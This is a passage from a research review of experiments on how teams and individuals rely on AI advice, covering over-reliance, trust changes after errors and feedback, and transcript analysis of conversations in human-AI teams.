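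The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied were even harder to mislead. The nine teams had 23 players in total, who had competed for an average of 3.2 years. For each question, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

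Teams over-relied on AI, giving up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer, on only 1.7% of the relevant occasions. They under-relied on it, failing to replace a wrong answer with a correct AI answer, on 3.9%. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other AI was right.

Agreement between two AIs is evidence that they are right, but they can also agree because they share a flaw. The tournament's 16 AI systems drew on a handful of underlying language models, so a second AI did not always provide an independent opinion. People also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was correct.

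### When each member holds different facts

In the experiments so far, all group members saw the same material, but teams at work often have to combine facts that only one member knows. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds different facts and nobody can identify the best option alone.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, asked 81 teams of students to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Every member knew the best candidate's weaknesses and the others' strengths, but most of the remaining facts were divided among the members, so a team that discussed only what everyone knew would choose the wrong person.

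Teams of three without AI chose the best candidate 28% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. The other teams worked with Alex, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and did not know how many of the facts it had. In some of these teams, Alex joined three people and had all the facts. It recommended the best candidate, and 68% of these teams chose correctly. In the rest, Alex replaced the third member and had only that person's facts, so it recommended a wrong candidate, and 29% of these teams chose correctly.

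Teams accepted the fully informed Alex's advice 79% of the time and the partly informed Alex's advice 41% of the time, so they could to some extent tell good recommendations from bad ones. But a team that copied the fully informed Alex without thinking would have been right every time, so those teams' success does not show that they checked its advice well.

The partly informed Alex gave accurate facts but the wrong recommendation, so a team had to reject the recommendation and still use the facts to find the best candidate. These teams talked more, questioned Alex more often and trusted it less, but they did no better than teams without AI. All eight that succeeded had at least one member who had preferred the best candidate before the discussion.

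Zercher and colleagues suggest that members were suspicious of Alex's facts because no one else in the team could confirm them. If so, people who were rightly sceptical of the recommendation also discounted information they needed. Counting only whether teams accepted recommendations would miss that mistake. The poor result may also be due to these teams having two human members instead of three. No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether a group handles an AI's advice better than an individual would.

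### What a group loses when everyone asks the same AI

A group can also do worse because its members have become too similar. In experiments by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), reported in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. Their knowledge of things the AI did not know, which the researchers call unique human knowledge, declined. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups, those with AI advice were far less effective than those without it.

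Suppose three people each answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three instead copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the vote's accuracy falls to 75% because all three are wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

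People rarely copy all of the AI's answers. The next table is based on the assumptions that each person copies the AI on a random share of the questions and judges the rest as before, and that the AI's mistakes are independent of people's own mistakes.

| Share of questions copied | Each person right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 25% | 71.3% | 78.8% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
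| 100% | 75% | 75% |

A little copying does no harm in this example because the AI contributes information of its own. If only one of the three members always copies the AI and the other two judge for themselves, the majority is right 80.5% of the time. The same AI can therefore make the group more or less accurate, depending on how many members copy it.

The loss from copying the AI also depends on group size. Eleven independent people with the same ability would be right 92% of the time by majority vote, so they would lose 17 percentage points if they all copied the AI, compared with 3.4 for a group of three. This fits the findings of Fügener and colleagues as summarised by Meske and colleagues: smaller groups benefit from AI, while larger ones may do worse.

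The argument depends on people making different mistakes. If all three always made the same mistakes, their vote would be right only 70% of the time, and copying the AI would improve that to 75%. In real groups, people share some mistakes but not all. They also talk, whereas the simulated groups only pooled their answers. Someone who knows why the AI is wrong may convince two colleagues who copied it and would otherwise have outvoted them. Fügener and colleagues propose giving each person different, personalised advice, which worked well in their tests for individuals and for simulated groups.

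### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain the disagreement. Two of them had no participants working alone.

| Experiment | Task | Did people answer before seeing the advice? | Over-reliance in groups, compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Monitoring a simulated flight | No | About the same |
| Chiang and colleagues | Predicting reoffending | No | Higher |
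| Natali and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Yes, privately | Lower |
| Gor and colleagues | Trivia questions | Yes, as a team | No comparison |
| Zercher and colleagues | Choosing a job candidate | Yes, privately | No comparison |

The chatroom's 68% is based on final answers and the quiz's 1.7% on changed answers, but the quiz results allow a rough conversion. Both AIs were wrong on 22.4% of the questions, and teams gave an answer different from both AIs on only 7.7% of all questions. Even if all of that 7.7% fell among the questions that both AIs got wrong, teams still gave one of the AIs' wrong answers on the other 14.7%. Measured by final answers, their over-reliance when both AIs were wrong was therefore at least 66% (14.7/22.4), almost the same as in the chatroom.

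On about half of the questions, the quiz players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. One team would say "AI, take the wheel" when it did so. This was not necessarily careless, because a team with no idea of the answer loses nothing by submitting an AI's guess. Chiang and colleagues measured reliance in the same way for chatroom groups and individuals, so the measure can't explain why the groups relied more on AI.

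Groups resisted wrong advice best in the two experiments where participants answered before seeing the advice and researchers then counted changed answers. A first answer gives members something to defend, and private answers may also reveal that one of them disagrees with the AI. But the individuals in Natali and colleagues' study also answered first, and they gave up correct answers more often than the groups did. Answering first therefore can't fully explain the groups' resistance, though it may help more when there are several first answers to compare.

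The puzzle groups that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's were misled less often than those that saw the AI's answer first, but they were also slower to accept correct advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that the early discussion entrenched the groups' views. However, there were very few of these groups, and they had only one minute to consider the advice.

Quiz teams got feedback over several rounds by seeing when their AI teammates were right and wrong. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of times teams picked the correct one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The chatroom groups had feedback only during practice, on eight defendants, which is too little to learn when a model can be trusted. Feedback probably helped the quiz players, but it does not explain the puzzle groups' results. Natali and colleagues describe no feedback between puzzles, and their AI's run of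 nine correct answers should have encouraged over-reliance.

The quiz players knew their subject, while the chatroom participants were online workers with no particular knowledge of criminal justice. Expertise makes it easier to spot a wrong answer, but some of the strongest quiz teams under-relied on the AI. Some of the weakest over-relied on it, and teams in the middle had the best balance. Groups don't need experts to resist bad advice, since the students who solved logic puzzles did so without being specialists.

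**Whether members can verify an answer.** Members could check answers to the puzzles but not predictions in the chatroom, which is probably the most important difference between the two. If someone says that the next number after 2, 6, 12 and 20 is 30 because the gaps grow by two, the others can see that this works, even if the AI gave a different answer. One member who understands the puzzle can therefore correct the whole group. In the chatroom, nobody could prove that a defendant would not reoffend, so a member who correctly doubted the model could offer only an opinion against its prediction.

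Another part of the quiz tournament offers some further support. In it, AI teammates could answer for the team before the players had seen the answer, unless the team had muted them. The same players had rarely let a wrong suggestion replace a correct answer, but here they were often too slow to intervene, and 73% of their decisions to mute an AI came later than would have been best. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a team has no reason to mute an AI until it has seen the AI make mistakes.

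The flight experiments show that being able to check advice is not enough to stop people from following it when it is wrong. Skitka's students could have checked every instruction against gauges they knew to be accurate, but most of the time they still followed the wrong instructions. They also had to keep a moving target in view with a joystick while the instructions arrived, whereas the puzzle groups had two minutes for a single question.

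## Experiments that track reliance from one decision to the next

Most of the group experiments give one average for a whole session. If people followed wrong advice 60% of the time, the rate may have been steady, or it may have risen from 30% to 90%. Researchers have to measure reliance or trust repeatedly to tell the difference. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out a common procedure. People answer each question before and after seeing the AI's advice, as they do for the changed-answer measure. They then find out whether their answer and the advice were right, and rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before the next question.

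Nearly all these experiments test people working alone, usually in one sitting. They show how one team member's reliance might change within a session, but they leave out what colleagues tell each other.

### Do long sessions cause over-reliance?

By the early 2020s many experiments had found over-reliance, but they often asked people to make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row. Bored participants may stop thinking, in which case the results would reflect the design of the experiments more than how people use AI at work. Zhang, Tong and colleagues in Munich investigated this possibility in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023).

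Researchers asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from a list of five. Each biography appeared below a prediction from a simple statistical model that was right 80% of the time. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could calculate over-reliance ten times.

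Among people in the single session who saw no explanations of the predictions, the fitted trend in over-reliance rose from 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time spent on each biography fell from 24 seconds to 10. They were probably making less effort, although practice would also have made them faster.

Short sessions didn't clearly reduce over-reliance. It still rose when the model's predictions were explained with highlighted words, and fell very slightly when they weren't. People with short sessions over-relied more in the block-by-block analysis, but there was no significant difference in participants' overall rates. The second analysis is more trustworthy because the first treats ten measurements of the same people as independent. Each version of the experiment also had only about 12 people, so one person could move a block's figure by 8 percentage points.

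Participants complained about the number of sessions, so ten short sessions may have been as tiresome as one long one. The experiment was inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues note that people might come to trust an AI more over time regardless of how the tasks are spaced.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

More recent experiments with language models suggest that feedback matters a lot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of these with an AI advisor that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. The researchers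 counted how often students switched to the AI's answer when they had disagreed with it.

In one experiment, 128 students never learned which answers were right. Their reliance showed no systematic change over the first four conversations, and the AI's record made no difference to the fifth. The AI persuaded 90% of students in the fifth conversation if it had been right all four times, and 89% if it had been wrong all four times. Both figures are so high partly because the fifth question was one that each student had been very unsure about.

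This flat curve is compatible with the rising one in Munich, where over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points for every five biographies. An experiment with five conversations could not detect such a small change. In a later experiment, one group without feedback did become easier to persuade over the first four conversations. Its persuasion rate rose from 65% to 100%, but the 100% is based on only 18 cases.

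The students noticed some of the AI's errors. Over the first four conversations, the AI that was always right persuaded them in 83% of disagreements, and the AI that was always wrong in 53%. They often rejected a false argument but were no more sceptical in the next conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the AI is unreliable. Similarly, someone who corrects an AI's drafts every week might never change their opinion of it.

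### What feedback changes

In a second experiment with 123 students, the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, and the AIs' persuasion rates diverged. Over the first four conversations, the share of disagreeing students who were persuaded rose from 80% to 95% for the AI that was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% for the AI that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. Each of these percentages is based on only about 20 people.

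A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned people to feedback or no feedback at random. Some only saw a one-line hint, but about half had conversations as before. The fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The share who gave in is therefore over-reliance by the changed-answer measure:

| The AI's previous four answers | Over-reliance with feedback | Over-reliance without feedback |
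|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from an AI with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. When an AI that had been right four times out of four gave its first wrong answer, 67% of the students who had received feedback abandoned a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received none. With about 50 students in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The feedback was accurate, but it led students to trust the AI too much. Teams whose AI is nearly always right face the same danger.

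The hint, which named an answer without giving reasons, misled far fewer people (25% after a good record with feedback and 6% after a bad one), so much of the over-reliance came from the AI's arguments. The percentages could be quite different at work, because an AI that errs by accident may argue differently from one instructed to persuade, and the students earned nothing for being right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors and gave participants feedback throughout. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it, while the human advisors persuaded 50%. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the advisor usually argued for the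 truth in the first conversations and did so only half the time in the last. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the AI's success rate rose from 74% to 90%. A good record therefore seems to increase reliance, even though reliance is already high at the start.

An older experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), found that trust changed less steadily. It generally rose as people saw the AI do well, but dropped after any case in which following the AI had made them less accurate. Their next prediction also tended to be worse, so they lost some of the benefit of good advice.

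In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how much people react to an AI's errors. They showed 577 people an AI's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the diagram correctly. Participants didn't see the results of their own attempts until the end, so the experiment measures reliance after a fixed amount of experience, not how it changes from one attempt to the next.

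More errors led to lower bids, but the effect was modest. Average bids fell by 6 cents, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. To someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate, a try would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions to the AI, so they may have discounted its record because they doubted their own skill.

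Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because an AI failing at something easy is surprising. The average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. But in the questionnaire, people's expectations of AI fell more after failures on simple diagrams.

### The belief update gate

People can also see an outcome and not react at all. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on ten questions each about grammar, travel planning and pictures. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would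 be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a woman thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right, and is as sure of this as if she had seen it get six answers out of ten right. If the AI then makes a mistake, six out of ten becomes six out of eleven, so her estimate should fall to 54.5%. People in the experiment moved their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have, which would take her to about 57%.

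Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy was completely different. People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves.

An average of half a step can arise in two ways. Everybody might move half as far as they should, or half the estimates might stay where they are while the other half move the full distance. To find out which was closer to the truth, the same researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). After 67.3% of the questions, the estimate had not changed at all. Their model therefore has two steps:

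1. **Does the estimate change?** This depends on how surprising the outcome is. If somebody thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, a correct answer differs from her estimate by 20 points and a wrong answer by 80. In the model, the odds that she changes her estimate are about 2.2 times as high after the wrong answer.
2. **If it changes, in which direction and how far?** Among the estimates that moved, a wrong answer from the AI led to a figure about 19 points lower than a right answer would have, other things being equal.

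The first step is called the "belief update gate" because feedback has to pass through it before the second step matters. Excluding the estimates that had not moved raised the average update from 49% to 95% of the size that Bayes' rule prescribes.

The model separates reports in which the estimate changed from those in which it didn't, and the same person often produced both. Many people whose estimates hardly moved in one task revised them in another, so the data don't show that some people learn almost perfectly and others never learn. Leaving out the unchanged estimates removes the weakest reactions, so the average of the rest is bound to look stronger. Some people who left an estimate unchanged may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it.

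A few participants kept the same estimate throughout each task, even though their feedback was just as surprising as everybody else's. At the end, their estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the rest.

A smooth average curve can be misleading if individual estimates move in occasional jumps. For example, a group's average trust might decline steadily over ten errors because each error sharply lowers a different person's trust.

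### A team over three sessions

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* is the only experiment here that tracked whole teams. Each team had two participants and "Alice", a supposed AI played by a hidden experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. Together they steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One participant controlled its left-right movement, the other its up-down movement, and Alice its speed.

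Alice at first got lower ratings for leadership and helpfulness than the person in the same role in the ten all-human teams, even though Alice was an expert and that person was a beginner. Trust in Alice then rose over the three sessions, which were at least a day apart.

The teams with Alice nevertheless passed through fewer rings than the all-human teams. The gap was not significant in the first session but was in the second and third, so trust grew while these teams fell behind. Participants with Alice also talked less and pressed their controls more often. The researchers think they were compensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, which would mean they kept working around a teammate they said they trusted more and more.

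Pressing the controls is only an indirect sign of reliance, because Alice gave no recommendations for participants to accept or reject. The researchers asked about trust only in the teams with Alice, so trust in a human stranger might have risen just as much. They also ran the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the teams with Alice, rather than assigning participants at random. The experiment is better evidence of how people treat a teammate they believe to be an AI than of how they react to a real AI's mistakes.

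Some results for individuals should also hold for teams. A team cannot learn from outcomes that none of its members see, so it probably needs feedback as much as one person does. The quiz teams' improvement over several rounds is consistent with this.

However, a team has more chances than one person to notice a problem. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, one person's estimate changed after about one in three outcomes. If three colleagues reacted independently at that rate, at least one would change their estimate after about 70% of outcomes. The others would benefit only if that person spoke up and they listened.

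Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that in human teams, first impressions of a colleague quickly give way to experience, and that people keep relying on a capable partner who sometimes errs but withdraw fast if they suspect deception. With an AI, they may not be able to tell error from deception. Participants who had talked to Jones and colleagues' consistently wrong advisor thought it almost as likely to be mistaken as to be under instructions to mislead them.

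### Early errors and late errors

Findings conflict on whether an early error damages trust in an AI more than one that follows a long run of good advice. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of a research project, reports that early errors reduce trust more and that people tend to forgive later ones. A student experiment in a 2025 conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance found the reverse, with participants reporting more trust after an early error than after a late one. The weight of advice, which measures how far people followed the AI, did not differ significantly.

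In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came on the first image, the last or one in between. Participants rated their trust once, at the end. The researchers found that trust depended on the timing of the mistake as well as on accuracy, and they warn that a company could raise trust by arranging for a session to end on a success.

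Part of the conflict may come from when researchers ask users about their trust. Suppose a user's trust is the share of answers that have been right so far. If only the first of 14 answers is wrong, her trust starts at 0%, rises to 50% after the second answer and ends at 93%. If only the last answer is wrong, her trust stays at 100% until it drops to 93% at the end. The final figure is the same, as it would be in the Beta model, but her average trust is 77% with the early error and over 99% with the late one. Researchers who ask after every answer will therefore find that early errors are much worse, while those who ask only at the end will find no difference, or will find that late errors are worse if people give more weight to recent answers.

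Users also have to be able to spot the errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), first impressions of a system affected how trust developed only among people who knew the subject. In a team of specialists and non-specialists, an early mistake might reduce the specialists' trust without changing anyone else's.

The evidence on language models is partial. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Trust dropped at once and recovered much more slowly than people's ratings of the individual answers. Some participants still distrusted the model after many correct answers. Martell and colleagues suggest that early errors may do lasting harm, but no group saw a late error, so a mistake on the fifteenth question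 might have done as much harm.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show how likely people are to accept an error, not how much trust they lose once they know about it. When the AI argued for a false answer in the first conversation, it persuaded 60% of the people who had been right. After four correct answers and feedback, it persuaded 67%, even though they had been more sure of their own answer to this question than of any other. The experiment ended there, so it can't show how quickly those people would have lost faith in the AI.

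### The best-supported curve, and why trust can depart from it

| Experiment | What the researchers tracked | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Over-reliance | Rose slowly |
| Jones and colleagues, no feedback | Reliance | Mostly flat, from a high start |
| Jones and colleagues, feedback | Reliance | Rose after correct advice, fell after wrong advice |
| Biswas and colleagues | Estimates of the AI's accuracy | Moved in the direction of the feedback, about half as far as they should have |
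| *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* | Trust | Rose, with drops after harmful advice |
| Martell and colleagues | Trust | Dropped after one error, then recovered slowly |
| *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* | Trust | Rose over three sessions |

Within a session, the best-supported pattern is that people rely heavily on a language model from the start and continue until they learn that its advice was wrong. Their reliance may rise gradually as they make less effort. When they quickly find out whether the advice was right, they adjust their reliance to the AI's record, though often too slowly. The high initial reliance fits the first stage of the sequence of enthusiasm, dependence and disillusionment, and the falls after known errors look like a small version of disillusionment. None of these experiments removed the AI to test for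 dependence. Where an AI performed consistently well, reliance or trust generally rose or stayed high.

Stated trust can change differently from reliance because people also rely on an AI for reasons other than trust, such as having nothing better to go on. In the second of Jones and colleagues' experiments described above, students who had seen the AI fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They were very unsure of their own answers to the next question, and 61% of those whose answer differed from the AI's still switched to it. Biswas and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted the AI equally used it more when they were less confident in themselves.

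A trust rating also reflects a general opinion of an advisor, while reliance depends on the case at hand. People can find an argument convincing even when it comes from an advisor with a poor reputation. Ratings may also reveal differences that behaviour does not. Students who received no feedback estimated that the AI that was always right had made fewer errors than the one that was always wrong, yet they followed both equally often.

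Habit may also cause people's reliance on an AI to differ from their trust in it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check a chatbot's answers out of habit, whatever they think of it. An analyst who has always looked up the figures in an AI's summaries may keep doing so long after she has come to trust it. Habit may also lead a colleague who has never checked the figures to keep using the summaries after he has stopped believing them.

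## Studies of what team members say to each other and to the AI

Reliance scores and trust ratings don't show how a team reached its answer. Two teams may both submit an AI's wrong answer, one after a long argument and the other because somebody typed "ok". Transcripts can show the difference because they record who made a proposal, who questioned it and whether anybody discussed the AI's output before the team adopted it. In Chiang and colleagues' chatroom experiment, for example, the researchers learned only from the chat logs that some groups had used the model's prediction as a tiebreaker.

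### How researchers turn conversation into data

Traditionally, people read a transcript or watch a video and label each part, for example as "making a plan" or "correcting a mistake". Two people usually label some of the same material so that researchers can see how often the two agree. This is slow, but a person can tell a challenge from a polite question.

Software can process far more text. The simplest programs count words of a certain kind, such as "we" and "our". Group Communication Analysis (GCA), which Dowell, Nixon and Graesser (2018) introduced in *Group communication analysis*, also looks at how each message relates to the others. It gives every member of a conversation six scores:

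| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Participation | The member's share of the messages, compared with an equal share |
| Responsivity | How closely her messages relate to what others wrote before |
| Social impact | How closely other people's later messages relate to hers |
| Internal cohesion | How closely her messages relate to her own earlier ones |
| Newness | How much of what she writes has not yet come up in the conversation |
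| Communication density | How much content she conveys per word |

Participation is a member's share of the team's messages minus an equal share. In a team of three, an equal share is 33%, so someone who sends 40% of the messages scores 0.07 and someone who sends 30% scores −0.03.

The other measures depend on comparing the meanings of messages. Dowell and colleagues used latent semantic analysis, in which a program finds which words tend to occur in the same passages across a large collection of texts. It places each word in a space with a few hundred dimensions, where "oxygen" is near "breathe" and far from "invoice". Two messages are similar if their words lie close together. The program compares each message with the one before it, the one before that and so on, because people in a group chat often answer something from several messages ago.

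Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI are deciding what to salvage from a crashed spacecraft. Ana writes that oxygen should come first. Ben replies that nobody can breathe without it and suggests water for second place. The AI then says that oxygen is first and water second. Ben's message is responsive to Ana's, which therefore has social impact, and his suggestion about water is new. The AI's message is also responsive but adds nothing new. If the AI keeps repeating the list, its internal cohesion will rise. Dowell and colleagues expect a moderate level of internal cohesion to be best, since a very high level can mean that somebody is only repeating themselves.

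A high responsivity score in GCA shows that people are talking about the same thing, but they could be arguing about it or echoing each other. Latent semantic analysis gives little weight to words that are common in all kinds of text, including "not", so it represents "oxygen should come first" and "oxygen should not come first" almost identically. This is a serious limitation for studying over-reliance, because researchers have to read the transcript to find out who questioned the AI.

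### The AI as organiser and secretary

Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, applied GCA to 74 student teams at an American university. Half the teams had three students, and the other half had two students and an AI teammate running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 salvaged items by importance for survival, either on the moon or in a remote, cold place. Every team member, including the AI, had a random nickname.

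The AI's participation score was 0.07, so it sent about 40% of its team's messages. The researchers had told it to write short, natural replies, but its messages were nearly three times as long as the students'. These figures suggest that the AI wrote roughly two thirds of the words in the chat. It scored lower than its teammates on newness (0.45 against 0.58) and much higher on internal cohesion (0.24 against 0.08), which means it repeated itself a lot.

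In the transcripts, the AI proposed ways to sort the items, set priorities and kept asking the others whether they agreed. Students often answered with a few words of approval. The AI was also bad at picking up tone. When a student wrote "fire" to celebrate the finished list, the AI took the word literally and explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

Once students realised which teammate was the AI, they increasingly treated it as what Choi and colleagues call a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again or put the items in order. Some also asked it whether an item was important, which handed over part of the decision and not just a chore like keeping the list.

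Choi and colleagues conclude that students with an AI teammate did less of the reasoning themselves and deferred more to the AI. They base this on reading the transcripts and don't report how often students deferred. The scores offer little support for this conclusion. Students with an AI used about as much analytical language as students without one, and their messages contained slightly more new information, though that difference could be due to chance. Choi and colleagues also don't report how good the teams' rankings were, so it is unclear whether deferring to the AI did any harm.

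### The social cost study

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), by members of the same research group at the University of California, Irvine, examines how an AI affects the conversation between its human teammates. The study compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the task. Each team had about 18 minutes to decide in a text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit with a storm building. Halfway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route. This made the decision partly a moral one, about what rescuers owe someone who has been reckless.

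The AI, a small Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, played a team member named "Clever Lamarr". It was the most talkative member of every team it joined and contributed the least new information. The students in these teams were less responsive to each other than students in all-human teams and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. These differences were present from the start of the session. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt.

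In the survival exercises, by contrast, students with an AI teammate were slightly more responsive than students without one, though the difference was not significant (0.092 against 0.08). The two findings may be compatible. Responsivity in the survival exercises covered replies to the whole team, so a student who paid less attention to her human teammate and more to the AI could have kept the same score. The tasks also differed, and a moral dilemma gives people more reason to care about each other's opinions and want to be heard than ranking oxygen tanks and matches does.

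Graffius (2026), a management consultant, criticises the study's design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. One problem is that students in all-human teams had two other students to talk to, while students with an AI teammate had only one. The researchers tried to correct for this by calculating scores per student, but people also talk differently in pairs than in groups of three. A third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would have helped to separate the effect of adding an AI from that of losing a person.

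It is also unclear whether team members felt undervalued because Clever Lamarr was an AI or because it talked so much. A human colleague who repeated himself and wouldn't let anyone else speak would probably have the same effect. Researchers could test this by comparing the AI with a human teammate instructed to talk just as much.

The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so the link between its dominance and students' feelings is only a correlation. If two students have little to say to each other, the AI's messages will make up more of the chat, and the students may feel left out for reasons unrelated to the AI.

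The study tested one small model with one fixed personality, in a single session, on about 80 students who had not worked together as a team before. Only three of the students with an AI teammate were men. Colleagues who have known each other for years might react less strongly, and people can get used to an AI or learn to ignore it. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a five-week study by the same group, found that some reactions to an AI teammate change after the first session.

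Other models may also behave better. On a test of teamwork in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the best current model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 82.2, while the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7. The test rates only the models' conduct, so it does not show whether people would talk to each other more if the AI were a better teammate.

The study's result is still plausible. A talkative AI with little to add may well crowd out conversation between people who have just met. This matters for over-reliance because team members can correct each other only if they read and respond to what the others write. But the study did not test whether the students accepted more bad advice, and Graffius notes that it had no strong measure of how good their decisions were.

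### Do students question what the AI tells them?

Zou, Zhai and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Information Retrieval*, studied younger children who used AI as a shared source of information. For six weeks, 201 fifth-graders from four classes at a primary school worked in groups of five or six on science projects about space travel. Some classes could ask a chatbot called Nano AI, and the others had printed materials. The researchers divided 300 minutes of classroom video into segments of 15 to 20 seconds and labelled each one with one of eight kinds of behaviour. They coded 577 segments with AI and 577 without. The five kinds of behaviour that differed significantly were:

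| Behaviour | Segments with AI | Segments without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 263 | 227 |
| Conflict management | 26 | 10 |
| Task planning | 57 | 79 |
| Reasoning about solutions | 9 | 35 |
| Monitoring and correction | 29 | 47 |

Children who used AI took part more and spent more time dealing with disagreements, but they did less planning, reasoning and correcting out loud. Zou and colleagues suspect that the children left some of this thinking to the AI. This is plausible, but each segment had only one label, so labelling more segments as participation left fewer for the other categories. The researchers also assigned whole classes rather than individual children, and with only four classes, one lively class could account for part of the difference.

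The paper's main claim is that the AI served as an "epistemic arbiter", a source of facts and pictures that helped children to settle arguments. In the classes with AI, planning tended to lead to conflict management, which tended to lead to reasoning about solutions. The statistical test for the second link is strong but based on very few events. The researchers recorded only nine segments of reasoning in those classes, so the AI can't have turned arguments into reasoning often, if it did so at all. Classes without AI had almost four times as many segments of reasoning.

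Using an AI to settle an argument can be sensible when the question is factual. Two children who disagree about whether Mars is colder than Earth can look up the temperatures and both learn something. Asking the AI to choose the better of two spacecraft designs can be careless, because the children learn only which one the AI picked. Most of the children's questions seem to have been closer to the factual kind. Of the 364 exchanges with the AI, 60% were requests for knowledge, such as facts and basic explanations, and another 25% were requests for pictures or help with drawing.

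Zou and colleagues also report that the children rarely questioned or critically evaluated the AI's output. This would be direct evidence of uncritical use, but it is the researchers' general impression of the logs, without a count. The logs contain only what somebody typed to the AI, so they would not include a girl saying "that can't be right" when her friend read an answer aloud. The videos might, but the coding scheme had no category for doubting the AI. The drop in monitoring and correction from 47 segments to 29 is consistent with less checking, although that category could include correcting things other than the AI.

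### How an AI's clues change what a team talks about

An AI can also influence a team that doesn't accept its advice. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 20 teams of three or four people to solve a puzzle over a video call. Each team saw pictures of treasure chests decorated with gems and unfamiliar symbols, and had 40 minutes to work out the rules that determined which chests were cursed. One rule was that a chest had the "octopus curse" if its gems were not touching.

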